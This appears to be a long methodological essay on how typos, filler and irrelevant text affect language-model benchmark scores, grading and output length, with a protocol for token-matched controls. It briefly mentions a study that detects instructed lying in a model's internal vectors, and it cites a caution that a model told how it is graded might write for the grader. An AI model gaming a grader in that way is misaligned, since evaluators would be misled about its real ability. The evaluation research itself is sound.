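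No experiment has shown that token inflation from typos raises accuracy by giving a model more computation. None of these noise and retokenization studies included Claude Opus or Sonnet from version 4 onwards, the models most likely to show such an effect. Opus 4.5 gains about ten points on arithmetic from counting to 30, which takes at least 30 tokens. If the gain grew evenly with length, the three tokens that typos add to an average GSM8K problem would add at most one point, even if they all came after the question. However, the first few tokens could add more than the later ones.

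## Changes in output mistaken for changes in ability

Altering a prompt can change how a model writes its answer, which can raise or lower its score from a grading program even when the model solves the problem equally well. This is how typos made Anthropic's Haiku models look better at programming. Altered prompts can also change how much a model writes, which usually affects the computation behind an answer far more than a few extra tokens in the prompt do.

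### Typos and the Haiku models

*Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up* describes an experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. The experimenters wrote a program to add human-like typing errors to the prompts at rates of up to 16%. Most models still performed well at rates up to about 3%, which is how often people make errors. At 16%, which alters 12 of the 24 words in the study's sample text, the accuracy of the larger model Opus fell by 9%, while Haiku's rose by 22%.

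The experimenters first guessed that hard-to-read text makes Haiku try harder, much as students seem to remember more when the font is difficult. They had switched off the models' hidden reasoning, so they used reply length to measure effort. Replies from both models got shorter as the typo rate rose, so Haiku was not gaining by writing more.

The gain appeared in both Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, but not in small models from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families. Typos lowered Haiku's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

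The cause was the grader, which ran only the last block of code in each reply. Haiku and Opus often put several separate blocks in one reply. As the typo rate rose, Haiku switched from several blocks to a single one about 20% of the time. Suppose half of Haiku's replies contain a correct program, and 40% of replies end with a second block that only shows how to use the program. The grader fails every reply with a second block, so the score is 30%. If typos reduce the share of such replies to 20%, the score rises to 40%, although the programs are no better.

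Once the experimenters graded every block, Haiku's accuracy no longer rose with the typo rate. Changing the grader alone raised Haiku's score from 31% to 53%, an increase at least as large as the one they had first attributed to typos. The benchmark's official grader takes the longest block that is valid Python, and the grader in Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests, takes the first block. The experimenters think the first-block rule would also have underrated the models.

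Grading every block may also introduce bias. If a reply counts as correct when any of its blocks works, a reply with three blocks gets three attempts. Haiku more often wrote several blocks when the prompts were clean, so this rule could slightly favour clean prompts. The loss for Opus is also less certain than it looks, because Opus often wrote several blocks too and the same grader produced its score.

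### Extra tokens as an explanation for Haiku's gain

The apparent gain from typos disappeared after regrading, so it does not need to be explained by token inflation. One reader of the study had proposed that explanation, suggesting that typos lengthen the prompt in tokens and so let the model "think longer" while processing it, as repeating the question three times does.

The earlier results already counted against the extra-computation explanation. Typos add tokens on every benchmark, but Haiku gained on only one. The lack of a gain in other small models is weaker evidence, since they may be unable to use extra positions. Haiku probably can't use them either, because none of the three Haiku models Greenblatt tested clearly gained from filler on arithmetic.

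The experiment did not separate the effect of the added tokens from the effect of the damage to the words, so the regrading does not show that the tokens were useless. For Opus, which is more likely to benefit from extra tokens, a larger loss from the damaged words could be masking a small gain from the added tokens.

BigCodeBench is also a poor place to look for such a gain. Suppose typos add 50 tokens to a prompt and the model then writes a 400-token program. Each program token can attend to the whole prompt, which most of the typo fragments cannot, and each adds sequential depth. The extra 50 positions would matter little next to these 400, for much the same reason that repeating a prompt does little for a model that reasons in writing. Haiku's replies got shorter, so the typos might also shorten the program, and if they shorten it by 50 tokens, the total number of positions does not rise.

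A task with a one-number answer would be a better test, because the model would have to do most of its computation before writing anything and the grader would have much less text to misread.

### Shorter prompts, longer replies

A shorter prompt can produce a longer reply. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) tested the popular advice to save money by writing to chatbots in clipped language. At the mildest level, their program deletes articles, prepositions, conjunctions and a few other kinds of function word, so that "the price of a ticket to Rome" becomes "price ticket Rome". The table shows the average change per question across five benchmarks.

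| Model | Change in cost | Tokens added to the reply | Tokens saved in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +15% | 18 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +5% | 13 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +3% | 10 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | −3% | 0 | 15 |

With the shorter prompt, GPT-5.4's output grew by more tokens than were cut from the prompt. (The paper gives the version identifier of the original GPT-5 from August 2025, so the name "GPT-5.4" may be wrong.) Much of this model's output is hidden reasoning. In another part of the study, its visible replies to yes-or-no questions averaged about 56 tokens, but the provider charged for about 198, so measuring only the visible text would have missed most of the computation.

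With shortened prompts on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Haiku's replies grew from 170 to 192 tokens while its accuracy fell from 52.3% to 20.4%. Adeyemi and colleagues describe the longer replies as compensation, but the extra writing did not make up for the missing words. A model that has to infer the missing part of a question may well write more, so a longer reply can be a sign of difficulty as well as a source of computation.

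The accuracy figures also depend on the limits Adeyemi and colleagues placed on reply length. They allowed 400 tokens for the full prompts, 300 at the mildest level of deletion and only 20 at the strictest. At the strictest level, Haiku's replies on CommonsenseQA averaged 20.0 tokens, so the limit must have cut off essentially all of them. GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 89.8% with the full prompts to 0.4% at that level, but a 20-token limit would probably have ruined most of its solutions even with the full question.

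The amount of deletion may matter too. *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* (2026), a randomised trial, found that moderate compression of prompts shortened the replies while aggressive compression lengthened them. The paper's explanation is that moderate compression removes repetition and formulaic openings, leaving a clearer request, whereas aggressive compression removes information the task requires. If that is right, whether replies get shorter or longer depends on which tokens are deleted, not just how many.

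### Irrelevant text and the length of reasoning

A single added sentence can change a reasoning model's output by thousands of tokens. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) searched for sentences that make models fail at mathematics when placed after any problem. They used one language model to propose changes to the problems and tested these first on DeepSeek V3, which was cheap to run. They then tried the successful changes on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and extracted three such sentences: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer could be around 175.

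They added these sentences to 225 problems and counted how often a reply exceeded a given multiple of its original length.

| Model | Over 4 times | Over 2 times | Over 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 15% | 33% | 42% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5% | 16% | 28% |
| o3-mini | 3% | 6% | 17% |
| o1 | 1% | 10% | 26% |

A reasoning model's replies to the same prompt also vary in length, and the table has no baseline for this variation. Some of these replies would have been longer even if the prompt had not changed. But if adding a dozen-token sentence makes a model write 2,000 more tokens, almost all of the added computation is in the reply.

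R1's reported error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, but the higher figure counts a problem as failed if any of the three added sentences led to a wrong answer. Three independent attempts, each with a 1.5% error rate, would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. Unless the baseline also allows for several attempts, this way of counting could explain much of the increase. Individually, the sentence about savings multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, and the question about 175 doubled it. The sentence about cats left it unchanged, although the paper's summary says that sentence more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer.

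Long irrelevant texts can instead shorten a model's reasoning, as Rodionov and colleagues found when they added pages of Shakespeare to the prompt. To check that the prompt itself was responsible, they took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had almost finished, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, 26% of the time with 128 irrelevant tokens added, and 46% of the time with 16,000 added. The preceding reasoning was the same in each case, so the added text must have made the model more likely to stop.

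Output shrinks much less when a model's reasoning mode is off. For Qwen3.5-27B on the MATH-500 problems, irrelevant text shortened the output by 53% with reasoning mode on and 19% with it off. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which has no reasoning mode, the output grew from 925 to 1,162 tokens.

These experiments therefore don't show that irrelevant text lengthens or shortens reasoning in general. The two groups of experiments differ in the amount, position and purpose of the text. Rajeev and colleagues selected short sentences because they caused errors, and a suggested answer of 175 gives the model something to check, whereas Shakespeare's plays are easy to dismiss as irrelevant.

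A change in output length also does not reliably predict a change in accuracy. When a different problem came earlier in the conversation, Gemini 3 Flash used 74% fewer reasoning tokens on GPQA Diamond, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%, so many of the tokens it usually produced were apparently unnecessary. With Shakespeare in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b used 66% fewer reasoning tokens, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%.

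More reasoning can also accompany lower accuracy. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added unrelated documents, old chats or misleading text written for each question to prompts. The misleading text cut DeepSeek R1's accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, from 76.0% to 41.4%. They report that accuracy on noisy prompts declines as reasoning gets longer, and conclude that models misread the noise more as they reason further. But models also tend to reason longer about harder problems, which they get wrong more often, so the correlation does not show that longer reasoning caused the errors.

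Damaged spelling can lengthen the output as well. *Mind Scramble* (Yu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) found that models given scrambled text used more tokens and were usually slightly less accurate, although GPT-4 gained between 0.2% and 2.2% on the reading test BoolQ. *ExtendAttack* replaced characters in the prompt with numerical codes that the model had to decode. On HumanEval, OpenAI's o3 wrote replies more than 2.7 times as long, with about the same accuracy. The encoded prompt presumably contains many more tokens too, but the model does the decoding in its reply, so the number of input tokens would not have explained a rise in accuracy if there had been one.

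### Replies the grader cannot read

In some cases the score changes mainly because the grading program finds an answer in more or fewer of the replies. Adeyemi and colleagues also left the questions unchanged and told the models to reply in clipped language. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma 4 E4B rose from 36.5% to 71.9%. But their program found an answer in only 49% of the ordinary replies, compared with 88% of the clipped ones, and counted the rest as wrong. Among the replies in which it found an answer, accuracy was about 74% for the ordinary replies and 82% for the clipped ones. Most of the 35-point gain therefore came from the program finding answers in more replies. The rest may be due to differences in which questions had replies the program could read.

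The same problem probably explains a gain from shortened questions. Sonnet 4.6's score on GSM8K rose from 36.2% to 41.2% when function words were deleted from the problems. The starting score is far too low for this model, which got 97.1% of the same full questions right when the instructions asked for step-by-step reasoning and a last line beginning with "Answer:". GPT-4o's two scores on the full questions were 89.8% and 91.5%, so the problems were not unusually hard without these instructions. More likely, the grader misread Sonnet's replies or the 400-token limit cut them short. The five-point gain is therefore not evidence that shorter questions help.

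A perturbation can also remove something the answer format depends on. When Adeyemi and colleagues shortened multiple-choice questions with LLMLingua-2, it deleted the letters that label the options. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell to 6–7% for all three models they tested, well below chance. A model is unlikely to reply with the right letter when the prompt no longer shows which letter belongs to which option.

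Qwen3.5-397B provides the most extreme case. Baherwani and colleagues had it multiply four-digit numbers with ten solved examples and about 100 tokens of filler.

| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.6% |
| Fibonacci numbers | 92.1% |
| Dots | 92.0% |
| Counting | 89.2% |
| Prime numbers | 80.6% |
| The word "pause" | 11.7% |
| Random tokens | 1.5% |
| Animals | 0.0% |

All these fillers have about the same number of tokens, so length cannot explain the differences. Word lists made the model write long replies instead of short answers. When Baherwani and colleagues mixed animal names with Fibonacci numbers, a filler with one-quarter animal names was enough to make the replies so long that the server timed out. Scores fell to near zero because the model stopped answering in the required form, not because it had lost the ability to multiply.

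The model also scored 0.0% without solved examples, with or without filler. Ten examples are unlikely to teach a model to multiply four-digit numbers and much more likely to show it how to reply, though Baherwani and colleagues treat the score as a sign that the model could not do the task. The score also depended on how the model was served. They ran it on their own machines for this test, but through a commercial service it scored about 99% with or without counting.

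A more lenient grader would not fully solve the problem. If it accepted the right product anywhere in a long reply, the experiment would compare immediate answers in one condition with written calculations in the other. Filler could then appear to raise accuracy only because it made the model show its work.

### Checking the grader, format and output length

An experimenter can check the grader without running the model again by applying another extraction rule to the saved replies. If a gain appears when the grader takes the last code block but not when it takes the first or the longest, the gain probably comes from the layout of the replies. Reading some of the replies whose grades changed should show why. One reader of the Haiku study proposed having a second language model extract the code. That would handle more layouts, but the second model might correct mistakes in the code, so an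 experimenter would have to check that it copies the code exactly.

The share of replies with a readable answer should appear next to accuracy for both the original and the altered prompts. Adeyemi and colleagues accept a gain from clipped replies only if their program found an answer in at least 95% of the unconstrained replies. That threshold is a sensible minimum, but the remaining 5% could still produce a gain of several points, so a small effect requires a stricter one. The same check should apply to losses, where it would have revealed the failure of Qwen3.5-397B at once.

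Telling the model how the grader will find its answer can prevent some failures. The Haiku study recommends this, but warns that it may make the model aware that it is being tested, or encourage it to write for the grader instead of solving the task. Solved examples also help set the format, as long as they contain the same kind of perturbation or filler as the test question.

The experimenter should record the number of tokens generated for each question, including hidden reasoning, and the share of replies that reach the length limit. The limit should be the same for the original and altered prompts. Comparing only replies of equal length is a poor correction, because length depends partly on how hard a question is for the model, so the comparison would select different questions from the two conditions. Requiring an immediate answer removes most of the variation in length but tests a narrower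 ability. The method of Rodionov and colleagues is better suited to studying how a perturbation affects written reasoning, because it changes only the prompt and keeps the reasoning so far the same.

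## How to control for token count

Typos cause the extra tokens in a misspelled prompt, so controlling for token count also removes part of the typos' effect. Whether to control for it depends on the claim the experiment has to support. In the invented example below, the same typos lower a model's score by 5, 2 or 9 percentage points, depending on which prompts the experimenter compares the misspelled ones with.

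### Total effect or effect at equal token count

Suppose researchers collect real prompts and find that a chatbot answers the misspelled ones less accurately. People on phones may make more typos and also ask vaguer questions, and the vagueness could explain the lower accuracy. Phone use would then contribute to both the typos and the lower accuracy, and the researchers would have to control for it before they could draw conclusions about the effect of typos.

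When an experimenter inserts typos at random into a fixed set of questions, no outside cause links the typos to the token count. The typos add the tokens directly, which makes token count a mediator, a step between a cause and its effect. The difference in accuracy between the original and the misspelled prompts is the total effect of the typos, including whatever the added tokens contribute, and it needs no correction. Token count becomes a confound only when the experimenter uses that difference to support a narrower claim.

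A company that wants to know how its customers' typos affect its chatbot needs the total effect, including the effect of any tokens the typos add. Customers can't send the typos without those tokens. If the tokens make up for some of the damage, subtracting that benefit would describe a situation that never occurs.

A study of how well a model reads misspelled words needs to measure the effect at equal token count, which is the difference in performance between misspelled and undamaged prompts with the same number of tokens. Otherwise, a model that reads typos badly but makes good use of extra positions could appear to read them well.

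Two prompts with the same token count can still differ in other ways. The typo that turns "young" into "youneg" adds a position and replaces a familiar token with two fragments. Tao and colleagues use an edit distance that counts both changes, and they call this disturbance of the token sequence "a strong mediator, not the sole variable". Deleting a word changes the model's representation of the text more than misspelling one does, even when both disturb the sequence equally. A control prompt can reproduce the added position, the unfamiliar fragments or both, and the interpretation of the result depends on which it reproduces.

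For a prompting method, such as repeating the question or adding a page of advice, the added text is the treatment. Someone who only wants higher scores can compare the long prompt with the short one and accept the gain whatever its cause. But papers on prompting usually attribute the gain to the content of the added text, and testing that claim requires a comparison with an equally long prompt that lacks the content. This comparison can also save work, since nobody needs to write the advice if a row of dots works as well.

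### Control prompts and their flaws

An experimenter can use several methods to give an undamaged prompt as many tokens as a misspelled one. The first four rows of the table use an example from Tsuji and colleagues, in which a typo turns the three tokens of "a young swan" into four: "a", "you", "neg" and "swan". The last row applies to prompt repetition.

| Control | Example | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
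| Clean text, retokenized | "a", "y", "oung", "swan" | unusual splits do harm of their own |
| Filler after the question | "a young swan" and a dot | the dot is better placed than the typo's extra token |
| Filler before the question | a dot and "a young swan" | the dot cannot help with the question |
| Relevant text of the same length | "a swan still young" | the new wording can help or harm |
| Scrambled content | a second copy of the prompt with its words shuffled | the words still carry information, and the disorder can disrupt the model |

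Retokenization puts the extra tokens exactly where the typo puts them and leaves every letter unchanged, which is why Jain and colleagues call it "unusually clean". But it still affects the model. They compared the residual stream at a prompt's last token with and without retokenization, at successive stages of OLMo-2-7B's training. The average shift shrank during training in most layers but grew in the final layer. Most models also answer slightly less accurately when their prompts have unusual splits. If this lowers the control score, the typos look less harmful than they are.

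Retokenization also works only with some models. Zheng and colleagues gave models prompts split into single characters and scored the spelling and grammar of the replies, with a maximum score of 1. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, which have only been through pretraining, scored at most 0.32 for spelling and 0.26 for grammar. Models learn to handle such splits during supervised fine-tuning, the stage after pretraining in which they learn from example replies. With a base model, the control would therefore mostly measure the model's failure to handle the split text. The experimenter must also be able to pass token IDs directly to the model, but most commercial chat services accept only text. That excludes the recent Claude models, which are the most likely to benefit from extra tokens.

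Adding filler after the question is a control that can be used with any model, and it leaves the question intact. Leviathan and colleagues used a row of dots this way. In a typo experiment, however, every filler token can attend to the whole question, while most typo fragments can attend to only part of it. If the model can use filler, the control score will be too high, and the typos will look more harmful than they are. The filler may also help by acting as a cue, which a typo in the middle of a sentence would not do.

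Filler before the question has the opposite weakness because it gives the model no extra tokens in which to process the question, although it matches the total length and shifts the question to a later position. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from it. A few typo fragments near the end of a question might provide such tokens, and this control would miss their effect.

Relevant text of the same length comes closest to what a prompting method adds. Examples are general advice in place of the method's specific advice, or a wordier version of the same question. It reads like ordinary text, so it does not disrupt the model the way random tokens can. However, its wording can also affect accuracy. A longer version of a question may be clearer or more ambiguous than the original, and the experimenter would mistake the effect of that difference for an effect of length.

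Scrambled content is a suitable control for claims about meaning or word order. For prompt repetition, the control would be a second copy with its words in random order. The model can still look up facts at the shuffled words, so this control keeps part of the benefit of a second copy. But the disorder may also do harm, since scrambled filler helped less than ordered filler. If the control scores close to the ordinary prompt, the shuffled copy may have no effect, or its benefit and harm may cancel out.

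Masking the added tokens is not a sound alternative because it leaves gaps in the token positions, and models never encounter such gaps in training. Liu recommends supporting any claim about length with a control that has visible, neutral text at the same positions.

### One set of typos, three noise effects

The numbers in this example are invented. A model answers four versions of each of 1,000 questions. The typos add an average of 20 tokens to each question, and both control versions add as many tokens as the misspelled one.

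| Prompts | Accuracy (invented) | Loss from typos by this comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60% | 5 points |
| Clean, retokenized | 57% | 2 points |
| Clean, with filler after the question | 64% | 9 points |
| Misspelled | 55% | – |

Misspelling the prompts lowers accuracy by 5 points in total. Each control splits this drop into two steps, from the clean prompts to the control and from the control to the misspelled prompts. With retokenization, accuracy falls by 3 points in the first step and 2 in the second. With filler, it rises by 4 points in the first step and falls by 9 in the second.

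In this example, splitting correct words lowers accuracy more than the added positions raise it. The remaining 2-point drop is the effect of the wrong letters once the words are already split. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can handle wrong letters might want this number. But if typos lower accuracy mainly by breaking familiar words into unfamiliar fragments, the comparison has removed most of that effect along with the difference in length. Reporting "2 points at equal token count" would then make the model look far more robust to typos than it is.

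The 9-point estimate would be correct if the typo fragments helped the model as much as the filler did. The benefit from fragments is probably somewhere between zero and the filler's 4 points, since most of them appear before the model has read the whole question. On that assumption, damaged words lower the model's accuracy by 5 to 9 points, and this range reflects the uncertainty better than either end alone. For a model that can't use filler, the filler control would score about 60%, leaving a single estimate of 5 points.

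Instead of matching token counts, an experimenter can add enough filler to both prompts that the extra tokens from typos hardly matter. In Greenblatt's experiments, Opus 4.5 got nearly all of its gain from filler that counted to between 100 and 300. If both the clean and the misspelled prompts ended with such a count, the few tokens from the typos should add almost no further gain. The difference between the two scores would then mostly reflect the damage to the words. However, the model might use the filler positions to work out the misspelled words, which would make the typos look less harmful than they are in an ordinary prompt.

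### Token-matched controls in published experiments

Tsuji and colleagues needed an equal token count to find neurons that respond to typos. Some neurons help join the pieces of any split word, and these would be active for "you" and "neg" simply because there are two pieces. The researchers therefore built a "split dataset" of correctly spelled definitions, each randomly retokenized to the same number of tokens as its misspelled version. A neuron's score is its average activation on typos minus its average activation on the clean or the split text, whichever is higher. A neuron with average activations of 0.9 on typos, 0.8 on split text and 0.2 on clean text would score 0.1. Without the split dataset, it would score 0.7 and wrongly appear to respond specifically to typos.

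The study did not report how accurately the models answered the split prompts. Those figures could have shown a loss but not a gain, since the dataset contained only definitions that each model already answered correctly in their clean form. To detect a benefit from extra tokens, an experiment has to include questions that the model gets wrong without them.

The prompting study *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) used relevant text as the control. Models had to pick which of two forum replies had changed the original poster's mind. In the main method, the model analyses each reply six times, each time for a different persuasion strategy, such as distraction or an attack on someone's reputation. It gives a score from 1 to 10 after each analysis, and the reply with the higher average wins.

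The control also uses six prompts, but they ask for a general analysis of persuasiveness without mentioning the six strategies. The researchers wrote one long prompt and had GPT-5 produce five paraphrases, all longer than the average strategy prompt. Using six prompts was sensible because a single long prompt would have matched the input length but not the number of analyses the model writes. The table also includes a short general prompt that the model answers once for each reply.

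| Model | Short general prompt | Six long general prompts | Six strategy prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.5% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 61.2% | 57.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 60.0% | 60.6% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.1% | 58.4% | 61.8% |

Labruna and colleagues conclude that length does not explain the gains. The strategy prompts do score highest for every model, although for Gemini 1.5 Flash the advantage is only one of the 807 pairs of replies in the test set. But the size of the gain depends on the baseline, as in the invented example. When the baseline is the long general prompts instead of the short one, the benefit of the strategies falls from 7.2 points to 3.2 for Llama but rises from 1.6 to 5.2 for Gemma, which did worse with the long general prompts than with the short one. Making the control longer than the treatment is a cautious choice only if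 length helps, and for Gemma it may have hurt.

Irrelevant text can serve as a control even for long instructions. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, tested skill files, which are reusable instructions that a user puts in front of a task. The files, written by a language model, covered work such as cleaning data and writing database queries. They raised the average input from 287 tokens to 1,293. For the control, Huang replaced each file with advice on organising office supplies, with the same layout and a token count within 1% of the original's.

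Across 56 tasks and nine model configurations, the pass rate was 68.3% without a skill file, 67.5% with one and 66.9% with the office advice. If good advice had been cancelling out harm from a longer prompt, the real files should have done clearly better than the office advice. They scored 0.6 points higher (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 3.4), which is consistent with a small benefit but not a large one. Huang describes the office advice as a control and "not a harmless placebo", because irrelevant instructions can still change a model's behavior. Both kinds of text came before the task, so the experiment does not test whether extra tokens after a question would help.

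Experimenters can match the position of key text as well as total length. In *RoutePrism*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that keep only some records of earlier conversations. To test whether a lost record mattered, they wrote four versions of each prompt. One contained the record that supports the right answer, one lacked it, one had it restored, and one had an unrelated record in its place. In the experiment on an assistant that keeps its three most recent records, they used neutral padding to give the versions exactly the same number of tokens, and they made the evidence and the question start at the same token positions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 94.0% correctly with the record, 26.9% without it, 91.7% with it restored and 16.7% with the unrelated record. Neither length nor position can explain the 75-point gap between the last two.

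Even when lengths match exactly, the experimenter still has to choose the padding. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues measured how much accuracy changed when the assistant processed its records in reverse order. The change was 44.4 points when the padding was the word "one" and 34.9 when it was the letter "x", although both versions matched exactly in length. With 63 questions, the difference may be chance, but it is larger than any effect a few typo tokens are likely to have. The researchers treat the two paddings as separate controls rather than pooling them, so readers can see how much the result depends on the padding.

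Controlling for length also matters when measuring a model's internals. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) looked for signs of lying in the vectors a model computes. Nyoma measured residual rank, the share of the vectors' variation outside their eight strongest directions. Residual rank was higher when Qwen2.5-1.5B followed an instruction to give a false answer than when it answered honestly, but the instruction also made the prompt longer. To match the token counts, Nyoma added repeated "Note:" tokens to the front of the honest prompts.

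The padding raised the honest prompts' average from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for the lies. All 20 lies still scored higher than the honest answers to the same questions. Nyoma concludes that the gap is due to deception, not length, although the padding closed about a quarter of it. Length may account for more than that, because identical tokens produce similar vectors and so should add less variation than an instruction of the same length made up of different words. A fairer control would be a role-play instruction of equal length that asks for a true answer.

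### Counting tokens and choosing doses

Matching prompts by character count does not ensure that their token counts match. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) compared five ways of formatting the same questions, such as asking for the answer in plain text or as structured data. Mehta used spaces to give all prompts for a task the same number of characters, then recorded each request's actual token count. For each question, the spread is the difference in tokens between the longest and shortest versions, divided by the average length of the versions. The median spread was 4.1%, and only 61.2% of the groups of versions had a spread within 5%.

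Mehta then repeated the analysis on only the groups within 5%. The average accuracy range between the best and worst formats was 0.394, compared with 0.391 for all the groups, so the leftover differences in length did not produce the formatting effect. A tolerance of 5% is fine for an effect that large but too loose for typos. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, typos lengthened the average mathematics problem from 59 tokens to 62, a spread of just under 5%. The clean and misspelled problems would already count as matched, so the control would not remove the difference in length.

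Experimenters should count tokens with the tokenizer of the model they are testing. They should count the complete prompt, because a tokenizer can merge the end of the filler with the start of the next word. Altıntaş and colleagues observed that tokenizers with whole-word tokens tend to be more vulnerable to noise, while those that use smaller pieces split the text more consistently. A control that fits one model may therefore be too long or too short for another. Xu and colleagues matched the lengths of their prompts with an OpenAI tokenizer and gave the same prompts to Qwen3-8B, for which the lengths may no longer be equal.

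Papers should also give the amount of filler in tokens, not items. In Brauer and colleagues' experiments, a dot is one token but the number 5 is two, so fifty numbers take up about twice as many positions as fifty dots.

Testing several doses (numbers of filler tokens) can help distinguish extra computation from cueing. If a model uses the added positions for computation, accuracy should rise with the dose and then level off, but if the filler acts as a cue, the first few tokens may produce the whole gain. For a typo study, the most important dose is the number of tokens that the typos themselves add, which may be as low as three. Doses of 30 and 100 tokens can help show whether the model can use filler at all. The experimenter should choose the doses in advance and report all of them.

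An experimenter can also vary the token count through the choice of typos. Many words have some misspellings that add no tokens and others that add two or three. The experimenter could write two versions of a prompt, misspelling the same words each way, and compare the scores. This keeps the number of typos constant and adds the extra tokens inside the misspelled words, as ordinary typos do. However, a misspelling that splits a word into more tokens may also be harder to read, which would confound the comparison.

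### Testing the difference

Each question should appear in every condition, as in Greenblatt's paired tests. McNemar's test uses only the answers that change between two conditions. Suppose that adding filler to 1,000 clean questions turns 80 wrong answers into right ones and 40 right answers into wrong ones. The test divides the squared difference between the two numbers by their sum:

(80 − 40)² / (80 + 40) = 1,600 / 120 = 13.3

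If filler made no difference, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and the result would exceed 3.84 in only 5% of experiments and reach 13.3 in about one in 4,000. The calculation leaves out the other 880 questions because their outcomes are the same in both conditions.

The net gain here is 4 points, the same as the gain from 60% to 64% in the invented example. An unpaired test would put the probability of a chance difference this large at about 6.5%, so the experimenter might dismiss a real effect. But pairing does not make every 4-point gain convincing. If 400 answers improved and 360 got worse, the net gain would be the same, but the paired test statistic would be only 2.1. Brauer and colleagues' small net gain on sums of two facts passed the test easily, with a probability of about 0.0005.

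A few typo tokens are likely to produce an effect of roughly one point at most, and detecting an effect that small requires a much larger test. If 12% of answers change, as in the example, an experimenter needs about 9,400 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it, but GSM8K's test set has only 1,319. Most typo studies could therefore miss such an effect, and a result without statistical significance would not show that the added tokens do nothing. An experimenter can show this uncertainty by reporting a confidence interval. In Huang's experiment, the interval for the effect of the office advice ran from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 0.6.

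A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Mehta ran every prompt five times with some randomness in the sampling, and 42.3% of the prompts produced more than one answer. Xu and colleagues handled this by drawing several answers from each prompt. With one of their paddings, answers disagreed 63% of the time between the two processing orders but only 10% between repeated runs of the same prompt. Running the clean prompts twice provides the same kind of baseline.

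Repeated runs do not count as extra tasks. Huang ran every task three times and used the majority result, so each task counted once. Pooling models creates a similar problem. If nine models answer the same 56 tasks, one odd task can contribute nine changed answers, and McNemar's test would treat them as independent. Huang also calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, which avoids this problem.

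The experimenter should compare two controls directly to find out whether they give different results. In the invented example, the loss from typos is 9 points against the filler control and 2 points against the retokenized control. Both comparisons use the same misspelled prompts, so the 7-point difference between the losses is the difference between the control scores, 64% and 57%.

### A short protocol

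1. Write down the claim before choosing a control. If the question is how users' typos affect a product, compare the clean prompts with the misspelled ones, report the token counts, and stop there.
2. Count the tokens in both versions with the tested model's tokenizer, and note where the extra ones fall. This requires no model runs. If the typos add no tokens, or add them only before the question begins, extra computation on the question cannot hide a loss.
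3. Add filler after the clean questions, once at the typos' own token count and once or twice at larger doses. Each dose costs one more run of the test set. Before interpreting a gain, check that the grader can read as many replies as before. If a well-placed dose of 100 tokens brings no gain on the same task, a few typo fragments are unlikely to bring one, and further controls are probably not worth their cost.
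4. If the filler does help, put the same filler before the question in another run. A gain that appears only with filler after the question is more likely to come from computation. Report the effect of the typos as a range, with and without the filler gain.
5. Retokenize the clean text only if the claim is about wrong letters as distinct from broken words, and only with an instruction-tuned model that accepts token numbers directly. For most other studies, the harm from unusual splits makes the result too hard to interpret.
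6. For a prompting method, write relevant text of the same length. This takes the most work, because someone has to write the text and check that it doesn't contain the idea under test, but a paper that credits the content of its prompt needs it. A scrambled version is worth adding only if the claim is about meaning or word order.
7. If the perturbation adds thousands of tokens, also test visible neutral text at the same positions, since at that length the added tokens may lower accuracy.
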